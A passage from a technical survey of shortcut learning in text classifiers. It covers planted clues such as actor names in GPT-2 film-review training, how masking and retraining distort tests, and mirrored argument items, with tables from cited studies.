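Nonsense tokens are easy to control, but real reviewers do not write them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names instead. They found names in film reviews, kept two sentences from each review, and replaced some of the names with actors' names of the same gender. In one version, they planted Morgan Freeman's name in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify the reviews.

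The table gives average accuracy for four pairs of actors, with planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews.

| Test reviews | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Replacing the original name with one that pointed to the wrong label lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. Replacing a name that pointed to the right label with the original, which is closer to masking, lowered accuracy by only 15 points. Testing only reviews where the clue was correct would have made the shortcut look less harmful.

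To find out how GPT-2 processed the names, the researchers examined its attention heads, the units in each layer that each compute their own attention weights. They ran the same review with the planted name and with a random name of the same length, copied one component's output from the second run into the first, and measured how much the difference between the two label scores changed. Three heads in late layers had the largest direct effect.

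In GPT-2, the vector at each position depends only on that word and earlier ones, so any information about the label at the position of "Adam Sandler" cannot reflect what comes after the name. The heads carried this information to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision that bypasses the context. The heads and the first feed-forward layer, which supplied information about the name, reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

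The researchers used these findings to develop head-based token attribution (HTA). For each token i, it computes

HTA(i) = Σ Aₕ(i) × Dₕ(i),

where Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives the token from the end of the text, and Dₕ(i) is how far the information taken from that token favours one label over the other. The sum covers only heads whose output strongly favours a label. HTA and LIME were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones, but HTA usually left a wider gap between their scores. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs many.

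Switching off the heads with strong label signals reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews containing the "positive" actor, where accuracy rose from 31.6% to 61.8% but stayed 11 points below the score with original names. This is better evidence that the heads contributed to the shortcut than their high attention weights alone.

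### Shortcuts that no word list can mask

Masking a list of words can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut depends on those words. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), Zhou and colleagues distinguish three broad kinds of shortcut. An occurrence shortcut depends on a particular term, any of several synonyms, or any member of a category. A style shortcut depends on how someone writes, and a concept shortcut depends on the subjects a text discusses or the opinions it expresses about them.

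They planted examples of each kind in reviews, with the frequency depending on the star rating. For instance, they put "honestly" in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They trained BERT on these texts, then tested it on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

| Planted clue | Macro-F1, same pattern | Macro-F1, reversed pattern |
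|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.625 | 0.314 |
| "Honestly" or one of 14 similar phrases | 0.634 | 0.431 |
| A country or a city | 0.652 | 0.318 |
| Formal or casual language | 0.612 | 0.397 |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 0.605 | 0.271 |
| Discussion of a beer's aroma or appearance | 0.786 | 0.658 |
| Opinion of a beer's aroma | 0.905 | 0.694 |

None of the countries and cities in the test texts appeared in training, so a list compiled from the training texts would have included none of them. Removing a style would require rewriting whole sentences. The last shortcut is even harder to isolate, because BERT had to predict the rating for a beer's mouthfeel from a text that also praised or criticised its aroma. A reviewer can use "awful" for either, so masking the word would remove legitimate evidence along with the shortcut.

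In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted similar properties in misinformation datasets. They used Llama 3 to rewrite both true and false texts in different ways, for example with simple or complex words. In training, simple words might go with false texts and complex words with true ones, but in testing they reversed the pairing. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets.

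| Planted property | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 3 without task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 56.4% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 52.6% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.6% |

BERT's accuracy of 7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Because word choice always pointed to the wrong answer in the test texts, this accuracy means that BERT followed word choice about 93% of the time. After training on texts with planted sentiment, DeBERTa also became better at classifying sentiment in two other datasets, although its training labels recorded only whether texts were true.

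The attempts to imitate an author's age or gender failed, since human judges could not tell the versions apart. These rewrites are therefore a useful control. They lowered BERT's and DeBERTa's accuracy by only 4 to 6 points, so rewriting alone cannot explain the much larger drops. In a separate check, human judges were 91.2% accurate at telling whether an original and a rewritten text described the same facts, which suggests that most rewrites preserved the content.

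Wan and colleagues interpret Llama 3's stable scores as a sign that large language models rely less on superficial patterns. But Llama 3 was not trained on the planted pairing, so it could not have learned that shortcut. Its original accuracy was also only 58.8%.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The way a classifier represents the task may also affect its use of planted clues. A discriminative classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns how likely each text would be under each label, then chooses the label with the largest value of

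P(x | y) × P(y).

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, tested the suggestion by some researchers that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. Their first test used artificial numerical data in which one feature carried genuine evidence and another, the clue, matched the label in 90% of the examples. A discriminative network with 17,410 parameters consistently had higher worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and clue) than a generative network with 18,440 parameters, trained on the same data with the same procedure. A comparison between two small transformers gave the same result.

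The researchers then rewrote film-review sentences in two styles, pairing positive reviews with Gen Z slang and negative ones with Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training examples followed this pattern, generative GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy close to zero, while BERT's was about 0.27. The reported overall accuracy was about 0.90 for both, which cannot come from a test set with four groups of equal size, because a score of zero in one group would limit overall accuracy to 0.75. Differences in architecture and pretraining may also explain part of the gap between GPT-2 and BERT.

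Comparing two versions of GPT-2 avoids differences in architecture. The generative version is given the label first and estimates the probability of the text that follows, while the other is given the text and predicts the label. On online comments with natural associations between demographic groups and toxicity, the largest models trained from scratch had worst-group accuracies of 0.367 for the generative version and 0.540 for the other. The gap was smaller for the pretrained models, at 0.328 and 0.406. Kasa and colleagues argue that a generative classifier has to model every regularity in the text, including misleading ones. Their results are evidence against the idea that generative classifiers automatically avoid shortcuts, but do not show that they always do worse.

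### Are planted clues too easy to find?

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, rate planting clues as the most valid of the approaches they review, but object that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted clue than on other texts. Zhou and colleagues add that many earlier studies used unrealistically obvious clues, such as punctuation added to the start or end of a text.

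This objection gives more reason to doubt a method's successes than its failures. If gradient times input misses a token that completely determines BERT's prediction, it is unlikely to find weaker clues reliably. Gradient size finds such tokens, but it may still miss a natural clue that only slightly changes the prediction. Bastings and colleagues added harmless tokens to the ordinary texts, which made them more like the texts with planted clues, but the planted clues still determined the label perfectly.

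Eshuijs and colleagues answer part of the objection by varying how often the actor names appeared in training.

| Training reviews with a planted name | Average fall in accuracy from a misleading name |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8 points |
| 0.03% | 1.7 points |
| 0.1% | 10.9 points |
| 0.3% | 33.1 points |
| 1% | 71.6 points |

At 0.1%, the effect also varied between actors. In negative reviews, inserting the "positive" actor lowered accuracy by about 15 points for two of the pairs and by less than one point for the other two. The names could still mislead GPT-2 when they appeared with the expected label only 80% of the time, although the paper's text and graph give different figures for the drop in accuracy, 4 points in one and 9.6 in the other.

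Rarer names also affected more parts of the network. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head responded similarly to planted and random names, so a method based on a few heads might miss the planted ones. But these planted names hardly changed accuracy, so the classifier relied little on them.

Wan and colleagues directly compared planted word choice with natural properties of texts. They sorted unaltered texts by characteristics such as topic and style, then reversed the pairing with the labels between training and testing. Averaged over their 16 datasets, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.9% for topic, from 82.2% to 72.9% for style, and from 80.8% to 54.2% for how predictable a text was to a language model. Accuracy fell much further for planted word choice, from 80.2% to 6.4%. The comparison is rough, because some of the natural test sets contained only a handful of texts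 and the programs that sorted the texts could make mistakes.

A natural regularity may also have no measurable effect on a model. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a classifier could detect a signal of authenticity in artificially generated training data, but that this signal made no measurable difference to shortcut reliance. Planting a strong clue can show that a model can learn a shortcut, but researchers still have to test whether it learned the weaker clues already in its data.

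## Whether masking distorts the text, and whether retraining helps

Masking a clue word removes the evidence the word supplied, but it also leaves a gap that may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Either change could lower performance, so a tester may conclude that the classifier relied on the word when the gap itself caused the drop. Masking random words as a control helps, because it also leaves unfamiliar gaps, but some gaps may affect the classifier more than others.

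Hooker and colleagues made this objection in 2019. Hase and colleagues share the worry but reject part of the reasoning. They argue that if a single trained model's prediction changes when the tester hides some words, hiding those words clearly caused the change. A model trained on text with gaps would be a different model.

Their own objection is that the change in score can be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT on a dictionary that lists single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves [MASK], which never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so the classifier's score for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights. If the classifier happens to give [MASK] a 0.9 probability of being positive, masking "excellent" might lower the probability of the right label from 0.95 to 0.9, while masking "awful" lowers it from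 0.95 to 0.1. Another training run on the same dictionary could reverse the two results.

### How BERT and RoBERTa react to gaps

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, tested whether two similar transformers respond to masked words in the same way. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets and ranked the words of each text by importance with integrated gradients. They then replaced the words with the unknown-word token, starting with the most important, until the predicted label changed. Some predictions stayed the same even when every word was masked.

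| Dataset | Macro-F1 on intact texts, BERT | Macro-F1 on intact texts, RoBERTa | Predictions that never changed, BERT | Predictions that never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.910 | 0.920 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Toxicity in Wikipedia comments | 0.903 | 0.907 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Toxicity in other online comments | 0.836 | 0.830 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets about climate change | 0.650 | 0.746 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

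BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on intact Wikipedia comments but reacted to masking in opposite ways. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and hiding words in a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa mostly kept labeling harmless comments as harmless. BERT changed its prediction on 91% of the texts, so if the sample had the same mix of labels as the dataset, BERT must have labeled most of the harmless comments toxic at some point. The published averages imply that when BERT changed its prediction, about two-thirds of the words were already masked.

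Hiding each additional word can also have an erratic effect. In the film-review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words", hiding "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of a positive review from 99.1% to 71.7%. Hiding "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%, although neither word is negative.

Crothers and colleagues suspected that masking moves a text's internal vectors away from those of the training data. To measure this, they averaged each model's vectors over a dataset and compared the averages before and after masking. With half of a typical text hidden, the average for the climate tweets moved by a cosine distance of 0.46 in BERT and 0.34 in RoBERTa. RoBERTa's vectors also moved less than BERT's on Wikipedia comments, which may explain its stable predictions. However, drift alone is weak evidence of distortion, because hiding half of a text's words also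 removes half its content, and that should change the vectors of any model that uses the content.

Masking every word gives a cleaner test, because only the text's length remains. A classifier can then do no better than choose the most common label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found that RoBERTa models fine-tuned in the usual way scored below this majority baseline. Missing information cannot explain this, because always choosing the most common label requires no information from the text, so the models must have been responding to the masks themselves.

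Crothers and colleagues conclude that testers should not compare models by how they respond to masking. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they hid words until the prediction changed, and a clue-word test usually hides far fewer. Still, when two models lose different amounts of accuracy under the same masks, part of the difference may come from how each model handles masked words.

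### One missing word or half the text

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy BERT loses when words are deleted or replaced. They fine-tuned it on three tasks, then deleted one word at a time, replaced one word at a time with a word predicted by another copy of BERT, or deleted about half the words at random. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

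| Change to the text | Film reviews | SNLI | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Replace one word using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Delete about half the words | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

The drop in accuracy from deleting one word includes both the effect of losing evidence and any effect of the gap itself, so the gap probably accounts for a few points at most. If masking a single clue word lowers accuracy by 20 points on the texts that contain it, the gap is unlikely to be the explanation. Distortion is a more serious concern when a test hides many words, or when the texts are so short that one or two words make up a third of them.

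Filling the gap does not cleanly isolate the effect of strangeness, because BERT often restores the missing word. It guessed the exact word 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", for example, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98. Input marginalization, the averaging method described earlier, will therefore rate "stepping" as unimportant, however much the classifier relies on it. When Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer, scores for such predictable words stayed near zero.

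Pham and colleagues also explain why the averaging method did well in its original study. That study checked the rankings of words by replacing the top ones with BERT's suggestions, which favours a method built on the same suggestions. When Pham and colleagues checked the rankings by deleting words instead, the averaging method came last of four and plain deletion came first.

### Removing words and training again

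One reply to the objection is to train a new model on texts with gaps, so that the gaps are familiar to it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this method, called remove-and-retrain, for image classifiers, and Madsen and colleagues adapted it to language in 2021. They replaced the 10% of words ranked most important in every text with [MASK], trained a new model, measured its performance, and continued in steps of 10%. They then did the same with random words. If the models trained without the top-ranked words do worse than those trained without random words, the ranking has picked out words that matter.

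Pham and colleagues ran a test of this kind on film reviews. Their classifier was 92.6% accurate on intact reviews. When they deleted a random 10% of the words and retrained, accuracy was 89.2%. When they instead deleted the 10% that mattered most to the original classifier and retrained, accuracy was 74.6%. Both retrained models had learned from reviews with missing words, so unfamiliarity with such text cannot explain the 14.6-point difference between them.

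A retrained model may also do well by relying on a different clue word. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", hiding "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to identify a positive review. Performance would then fall little or not at all, even if the original model had relied entirely on "great". Madsen and colleagues therefore use the newly trained model to recalculate the importance of the remaining words after each round, so that "liked" is masked next. On a dataset of long, repetitive medical records, one of their ranking methods beat random masking only with this recalculation.

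The 2023 study by Madsen and colleagues lists three drawbacks of retraining. It takes a lot of computation, it can leak the correct label, and it measures a different model from the one of interest.

The leak arises when the tester uses each text's label to choose which words to hide. For example, suppose both positive and negative reviews say "great acting, awful plot". If the tester hides the word that most supports the correct label, positive reviews lose "great" and negative ones lose "awful". A new model trained on these reviews can learn that "awful" means a positive review. Hiding a fixed list of clue words in every text avoids this leak.

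A more basic problem is that retraining changes the model, and the new one may rely on evidence, or on a shortcut, that the original never used. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) show how large the difference can be in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* They deleted whole classes of words from eight language tasks and fine-tuned RoBERTa with the deletions in the training texts, the test texts or both. The table gives accuracy on five of the tasks with nouns deleted.

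| Task | Intact | Nouns deleted in testing only | Nouns deleted in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 91.3% | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 92.6% | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | 87.9% | 72.9% | 77.5% |
| Film reviews | 94.6% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Are two news sentences paraphrases? | 88.7% | 82.4% | 80.2% |

On the pairs of questions, deleting nouns lowered accuracy by 18.8 points without retraining and 7.2 points with it. The original model may have lost the other 11.6 points because the gaps were unfamiliar, or the retrained model may have learned to use verbs and question words that the original made little use of. The scores fit both explanations equally well. On the news sentences, retraining did not help.

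### What models can learn from very little text

High scores after heavy deletion do not always point to shortcuts, because some of the remaining words are good evidence. A review that describes a film as an "awful study" still contains "awful" after its nouns are removed. RoBERTa correctly labelled 761 film reviews when the nouns were removed in testing, and a dictionary of emotional words still gave the right sentiment for 383 of them. Talman and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on most of these tasks without understanding what the sentences mean, which is a fair warning about the benchmarks.

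RoBERTa may also have predicted some of the missing words. When the researchers masked the first noun in a news sentence, it predicted the exact word 34.1% of the time. Masking all the other nouns as well lowered this to 14.7%, so masking a whole class of words makes such predictions harder but does not rule them out.

Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, kept only stop words, which are very common words such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled them to remove any information in their order. They then fine-tuned BERT on the result. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

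| Dataset | BERT on full texts | BERT on shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp business reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| IMDb film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| Stanford film reviews | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Emotions in tweets | 98.4% | 57.8% |

On the yes-or-no questions, stop words alone gave more than three-quarters of the full text's advantage over guessing. Liusie and colleagues treat any such success as spurious, arguing that shuffled stop words mean nothing to a human reader. That is a little too strong, because the standard list they used includes "not", "no" and "very", which can reveal something about a reviewer's opinion. Still, few people would expect to judge a business correctly 77% of the time from shuffled stop words.

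These results show what a model can learn from stop words if it has nothing else. To test whether ordinary models use them, the researchers gave only the shuffled stop words to a BERT classifier trained on complete IMDb reviews. Its accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 68.7% for the model trained on stop words. The ordinary model may have learned less about stop words because complete reviews contain better evidence. It may also have performed poorly because the input was so unlike a real review, in which case 57.7% understates how much it learned. The out-of-distribution objection therefore applies to low accuracy on reduced text as well as to drops in accuracy after masking.

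In a third comparison, Liusie and colleagues took classifiers trained on IMDb reviews, ran them on tweets, and checked whether their predictions followed the stop-word pattern of the reviews. BERT's predictions followed it only slightly, while those of a similar transformer without pretraining followed it much more. Because the tweets had no words removed, gaps in the text cannot explain this result.

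### Fine-tuning with random gaps

A developer can avoid retraining for every test by including texts with hidden words in the original training. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each text to every training batch, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. This lowered BERT's accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised its accuracy on SNLI items with many words missing by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all the differences described earlier between ways of hiding a word.

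Madsen and colleagues developed a similar method in 2023. They leave half of each batch intact and mask the other half, drawing a new masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text. Unlike Hase and colleagues' range, this one includes the light masking typical of a clue-word test. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa did as well on intact texts as after ordinary fine-tuning, though it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. When all the training texts were masked, performance on intact texts fell and training often became unstable.

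Training a model on randomly masked texts may not prepare it for the particular words a test masks. Madsen and colleagues checked this by masking the most important words and comparing the model's internal activity with its activity on randomly masked texts. Only the models trained on masked texts consistently showed no significant difference. This does not prove that there is no difference, but it is a more direct check than most masking studies make.

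Training with gaps can also change what a model relies on. Hase and colleagues searched for the sets of words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, one such search lowered the confidence of ordinary BERT models by 55.8 points and that of gap-trained ones by only 31.6. They attribute the difference to the gaps being unfamiliar to ordinary models, which makes those models easy to push to an extreme answer. Another possible reason is that a model that often loses its best evidence in training learns to use several pieces at once, and so depends less on each word.

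This matters less if the developer deploys the gap-trained model, since the test then examines the model people will use. Retraining does not help an outside auditor who wants to test a classifier that someone else trained in the usual way. Madsen and colleagues' method also builds on pretraining with [MASK], so it does not directly apply to models trained to predict the next word. For those models, they suggest saying in the prompt that some text is missing.

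### Masking identity words to reduce false alarms

Masking clue words during training might also prevent the shortcut, because a model cannot learn from words it never sees. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tried this on hate speech from Reddit, Twitter and two sites with many extremist users, Gab and Stormfront. They computed PMI on each site, averaged the results and had two annotators sort the top 200 words and word fragments. The annotators counted slurs and words such as "kill" as legitimate evidence. The spurious clue words were either names for groups of people, such as "muslim" and "women", or unrelated words such as "people" and "streets".

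They trained BERT on posts with the spurious words deleted or replaced by a reserved token, then tested it on intact posts. They report macro-F1 and the false positive rate, which here is how often the classifier labelled a harmless post hateful when the post mentioned a group. The table shows the effect of hiding group names in the training posts when the test posts came from a different site.

| Trained on → tested on | Macro-F1, ordinary → masked | False positives, ordinary | False positives, names deleted | False positives, names masked |
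|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit → Stormfront | 0.696 → 0.635 | 16.4% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Twitter → Stormfront | 0.677 → 0.631 | 40.2% | 21.7% | 11.6% |
| Gab → Stormfront | 0.677 → 0.666 | 37.7% | 24.2% | 13.0% |
| Stormfront → Gab | 0.648 → 0.630 | 25.6% | 22.1% | 18.3% |

Masking group names lowered the false positive rate in all 16 combinations of training and test site, but it also lowered macro-F1 in 14 of them, by up to 6 points. Some of the drop in false positives may have come from classifiers flagging fewer posts of every kind, and so missing more real hate speech. Masking the unrelated words had mixed effects on both measures.

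Masking reduced false positives more than deletion did in every combination. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that deleting a word leads the model to associate its neighbours with hate, while masking the word leads the model to associate the reserved token with hate instead. The token never appears in the test posts, so this association does no harm there.

### Masking without a list of clue words

Ramponi and Tonelli needed people to decide which words were spurious. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, automate the choice. They first train BERT normally and use integrated gradients to find the three most influential words in each training text. A small network then tries to predict the label from those three words alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask them, which the researchers call soft masking. Hard masking hides them every time. Finally, they train a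 new BERT model to minimise

L = classification error + λ × JSD(p_original, p_masked),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the predictions for the original text differ from those for the masked one. The constant λ sets how much that difference counts. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test items and on sets designed to defeat known shortcuts.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Hard masking | Soft masking |
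|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| HANS (exceptions to word overlap) | 62.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| Fact-checking | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Fact-checking, first altered set | 55.1% | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| Duplicate questions | 91.0% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Duplicate questions, misleading word overlap | 33.5% | 41.2% | 41.8% |

Soft masking improved accuracy on every difficult set, with almost no loss on the ordinary ones. But the gains were modest, and the last model was still wrong on most of the misleading question pairs. A rival method that gives less weight to training examples with obvious clues reached 57.4% on those pairs, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones to 85.2%.

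The method cannot distinguish legitimate clue words from spurious ones. Li and colleagues introduced soft masking partly because they worry that hard masking would hide "excellent" in a film review. But "excellent" also makes the label easy to predict, so the small network would be confident and soft masking would often hide the word too. The study did not compare the method with masking random words, so some of the improvement may come from training on varied texts, as may also be true of the counterfactual classifiers.

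Much of the small network's own accuracy comes from leaked labels, so its score is not a fair measure of how much three words reveal. The researchers chose the three words from each text using the correct label and a model that had already trained on the same texts. Given only those words, the network was 97.25% accurate on MultiNLI training examples outside its own small training sample. The full BERT model was 84.5% accurate on new examples with every word available.

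### When one shortcut replaces another

Hiding the known clue words leaves unnoticed clues in place. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two clues in each of six datasets and treated only one as known. In a task about synonyms, for instance, the template was "What the group hate most is the sickness". The known clue changed "hate" to "like" or "love", depending on the label. The other clue was an added opening phrase that was the same in both sentences when the second followed from the first, and different when it did not.

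They then trained BERT with three methods for discouraging the known shortcut, none of which was masking. The table shows results for one of them, reweighting, which gives less weight to training examples that the known clue makes easy to classify. The figure for each clue is the share of predictions that agreed with it, so 0.5 means no reliance on the clue.

| Task | Known clue, before → after | Hidden clue, before → after | Accuracy without either clue |
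|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

The models stopped relying on the known clue but became no better at the tasks. Their reliance on the hidden clue increased in 15 of 18 comparisons across three methods and six datasets. The three exceptions all came from a method that trains the model to be less confident when the known clue is present.

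Masking the known clue during training would probably carry the same risk, since it also removes one easy source of evidence and leaves the other in place. If the classifier switched to the other source, a second masking test on the known clue would not reveal it.

Removing every planted clue might not have been enough either. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues planted only the known clue, so the models had no second one to use. On the pronoun task, accuracy without the clue was 50.3% for ordinary BERT and between 50.0% and 52.8% after the three treatments. BERT could not learn this task from the data it had, even with the shortcut removed.

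## Rewriting the text instead of masking it

A tester can avoid gaps by rewriting the text. A rewritten text can be as fluent as the original, and it has a definite correct label, which a masked text may lack. For example, "How can I [MASK] a person?" could be asking how to kill someone or how to thank them, so it is unclear whether a detector of harmful requests should flag it.

Suppose "kill" is the clue word in "How can I kill a person?" A minimal edit to "How can I end a person's life?" removes the clue word but leaves the request harmful. Another minimal edit, to "How can I kill a Python process?", keeps the clue word but makes the request harmless, because it is now about stopping a computer program. The harmless version comes from XSTest, a collection that pairs safe prompts containing alarming words with unsafe ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite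 Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest to train detectors of harmful requests.

The table shows how two invented keyword rules would label the three questions.

| Question | Correct label | Rule A: flag "kill" or "life" | Rule B: flag "kill" together with "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a person? | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| How can I end a person's life? | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless (wrong) |
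| How can I kill a Python process? | Harmless | Harmful (wrong) | Harmless |

Removing the clue word tests whether the classifier needs it to give the right answer, and keeping the word while changing the concept tests whether it is enough to cause a wrong one. Each rule passes one test and fails the other, so a tester who made only one kind of edit would miss a fault.

### Mirrored arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, kept the clue words and changed the correct answer. Each item in the dataset they used has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. The classifier must choose the warrant that makes the argument work. The dataset's builders wrote the wrong warrant so that, with the same reason, it would support the opposite claim. Niven and Kao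 could therefore create a mirrored item by negating the claim and making the other warrant the correct answer. The table paraphrases their example.

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a monopoly that harms people | Google is a monopoly that harms people |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
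| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google |

They first fine-tuned BERT 20 times on the original items. The best run was 77% accurate, close to the 80% that people without training achieved. The median run was 71% accurate, about the same as the best earlier system.

The strongest single clue was "not". In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time, but only 52% of the time in the test items. A program that chose the warrant with "not" and guessed on the remaining items would score about 51.5% on the test items, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. Niven and Kao also found clues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and in phrases such as "will not".

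BERT reached 71% in its best run with only the warrants as input. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. That sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. The median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added.

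The mirrored items are better evidence because a classifier that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant in both versions and get one right. A classifier that was right on 77% of the original items would be right on 23% of the mirrored ones, an average of 50%. BERT models trained on the original items had a mean accuracy of 50.4% on the combined set, and the best run reached 53.3%.

Unfamiliar wording probably did not cause this fall, because most of the negated claims already appeared elsewhere in the dataset. The mirrored items also do not seem to be inherently harder. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested models without training them on the task, by checking which version of each argument the model assigned a higher probability. RoBERTa-large was 54.3% accurate on the original items and 59.9% accurate on a version of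 the dataset with negated claims added.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. This is a reasonable conclusion about these models, which had only 1,210 training items. BERT was also better than simpler classifiers at exploiting the clues. A classifier that averaged word vectors had a median accuracy of only 56.9% on the original items, so its accuracy had less room to fall when the clues stopped working. A smaller drop would not have meant that it understood the arguments better.

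Mirroring makes individual words in the warrants uninformative, but combinations of words in the claim and the warrant can still predict the answer. Niven and Kao report that BERT did better than chance after training on mirrored items, which they attribute to these combinations. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had also added mirrored items to the training data, but its simpler networks then did no better than chance.

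In a commentary on the study, The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* proposes scoring classifiers by the share of predictions that stay the same when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. This score isn't enough on its own, because a classifier that gives every text the same label would score perfectly but mislabel half the texts in any set of mirrored pairs.

Newer language models do much better on the original task. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.908 for Llama 3.3 70B with a few examples in the prompt. The model was not fine-tuned on this dataset, so it had less opportunity than BERT to learn the dataset's clues. However, the dataset has been public for years, so the model may have seen some items before. The benchmark also does not include the mirrored versions.

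### Finding patterns and editing them out

Mirroring works for this dataset because every wrong warrant is the right answer to the opposite claim. Most datasets have no such structure, so someone has to find the clues and write the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava automated both tasks in UNMASK, the system that found nine clues affecting BERT and six affecting RoBERTa in MultiNLI. It works in five steps:

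1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. For MultiNLI it produced 625 suggestions from 5,000 examples, and 172 remained after the system had removed duplicates and faulty code.
2. **Filter them statistically.** The system tests each pattern's association with each label on one part of the data, then repeats the test on another. It corrects for the number of tests, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times, and keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
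3. **Screen the classifier.** The system looks at examples where a pattern points to the wrong label. If the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the next step. All ten did for both classifiers.
4. **Edit the texts.** GPT-4o removes the pattern while trying to preserve the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, decides which label the new text should have without seeing the old one. GPT-4o tries again if the edit fails either check.
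5. **Measure the shift.** For each accepted edit, the system calculates

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where "label" is the one associated with the pattern. A pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's average probability falls by more than 3 points and a paired significance test gives a p-value below 0.01.

The table gives five of the ten patterns. The shifts are for BERT, averaged over three training runs.

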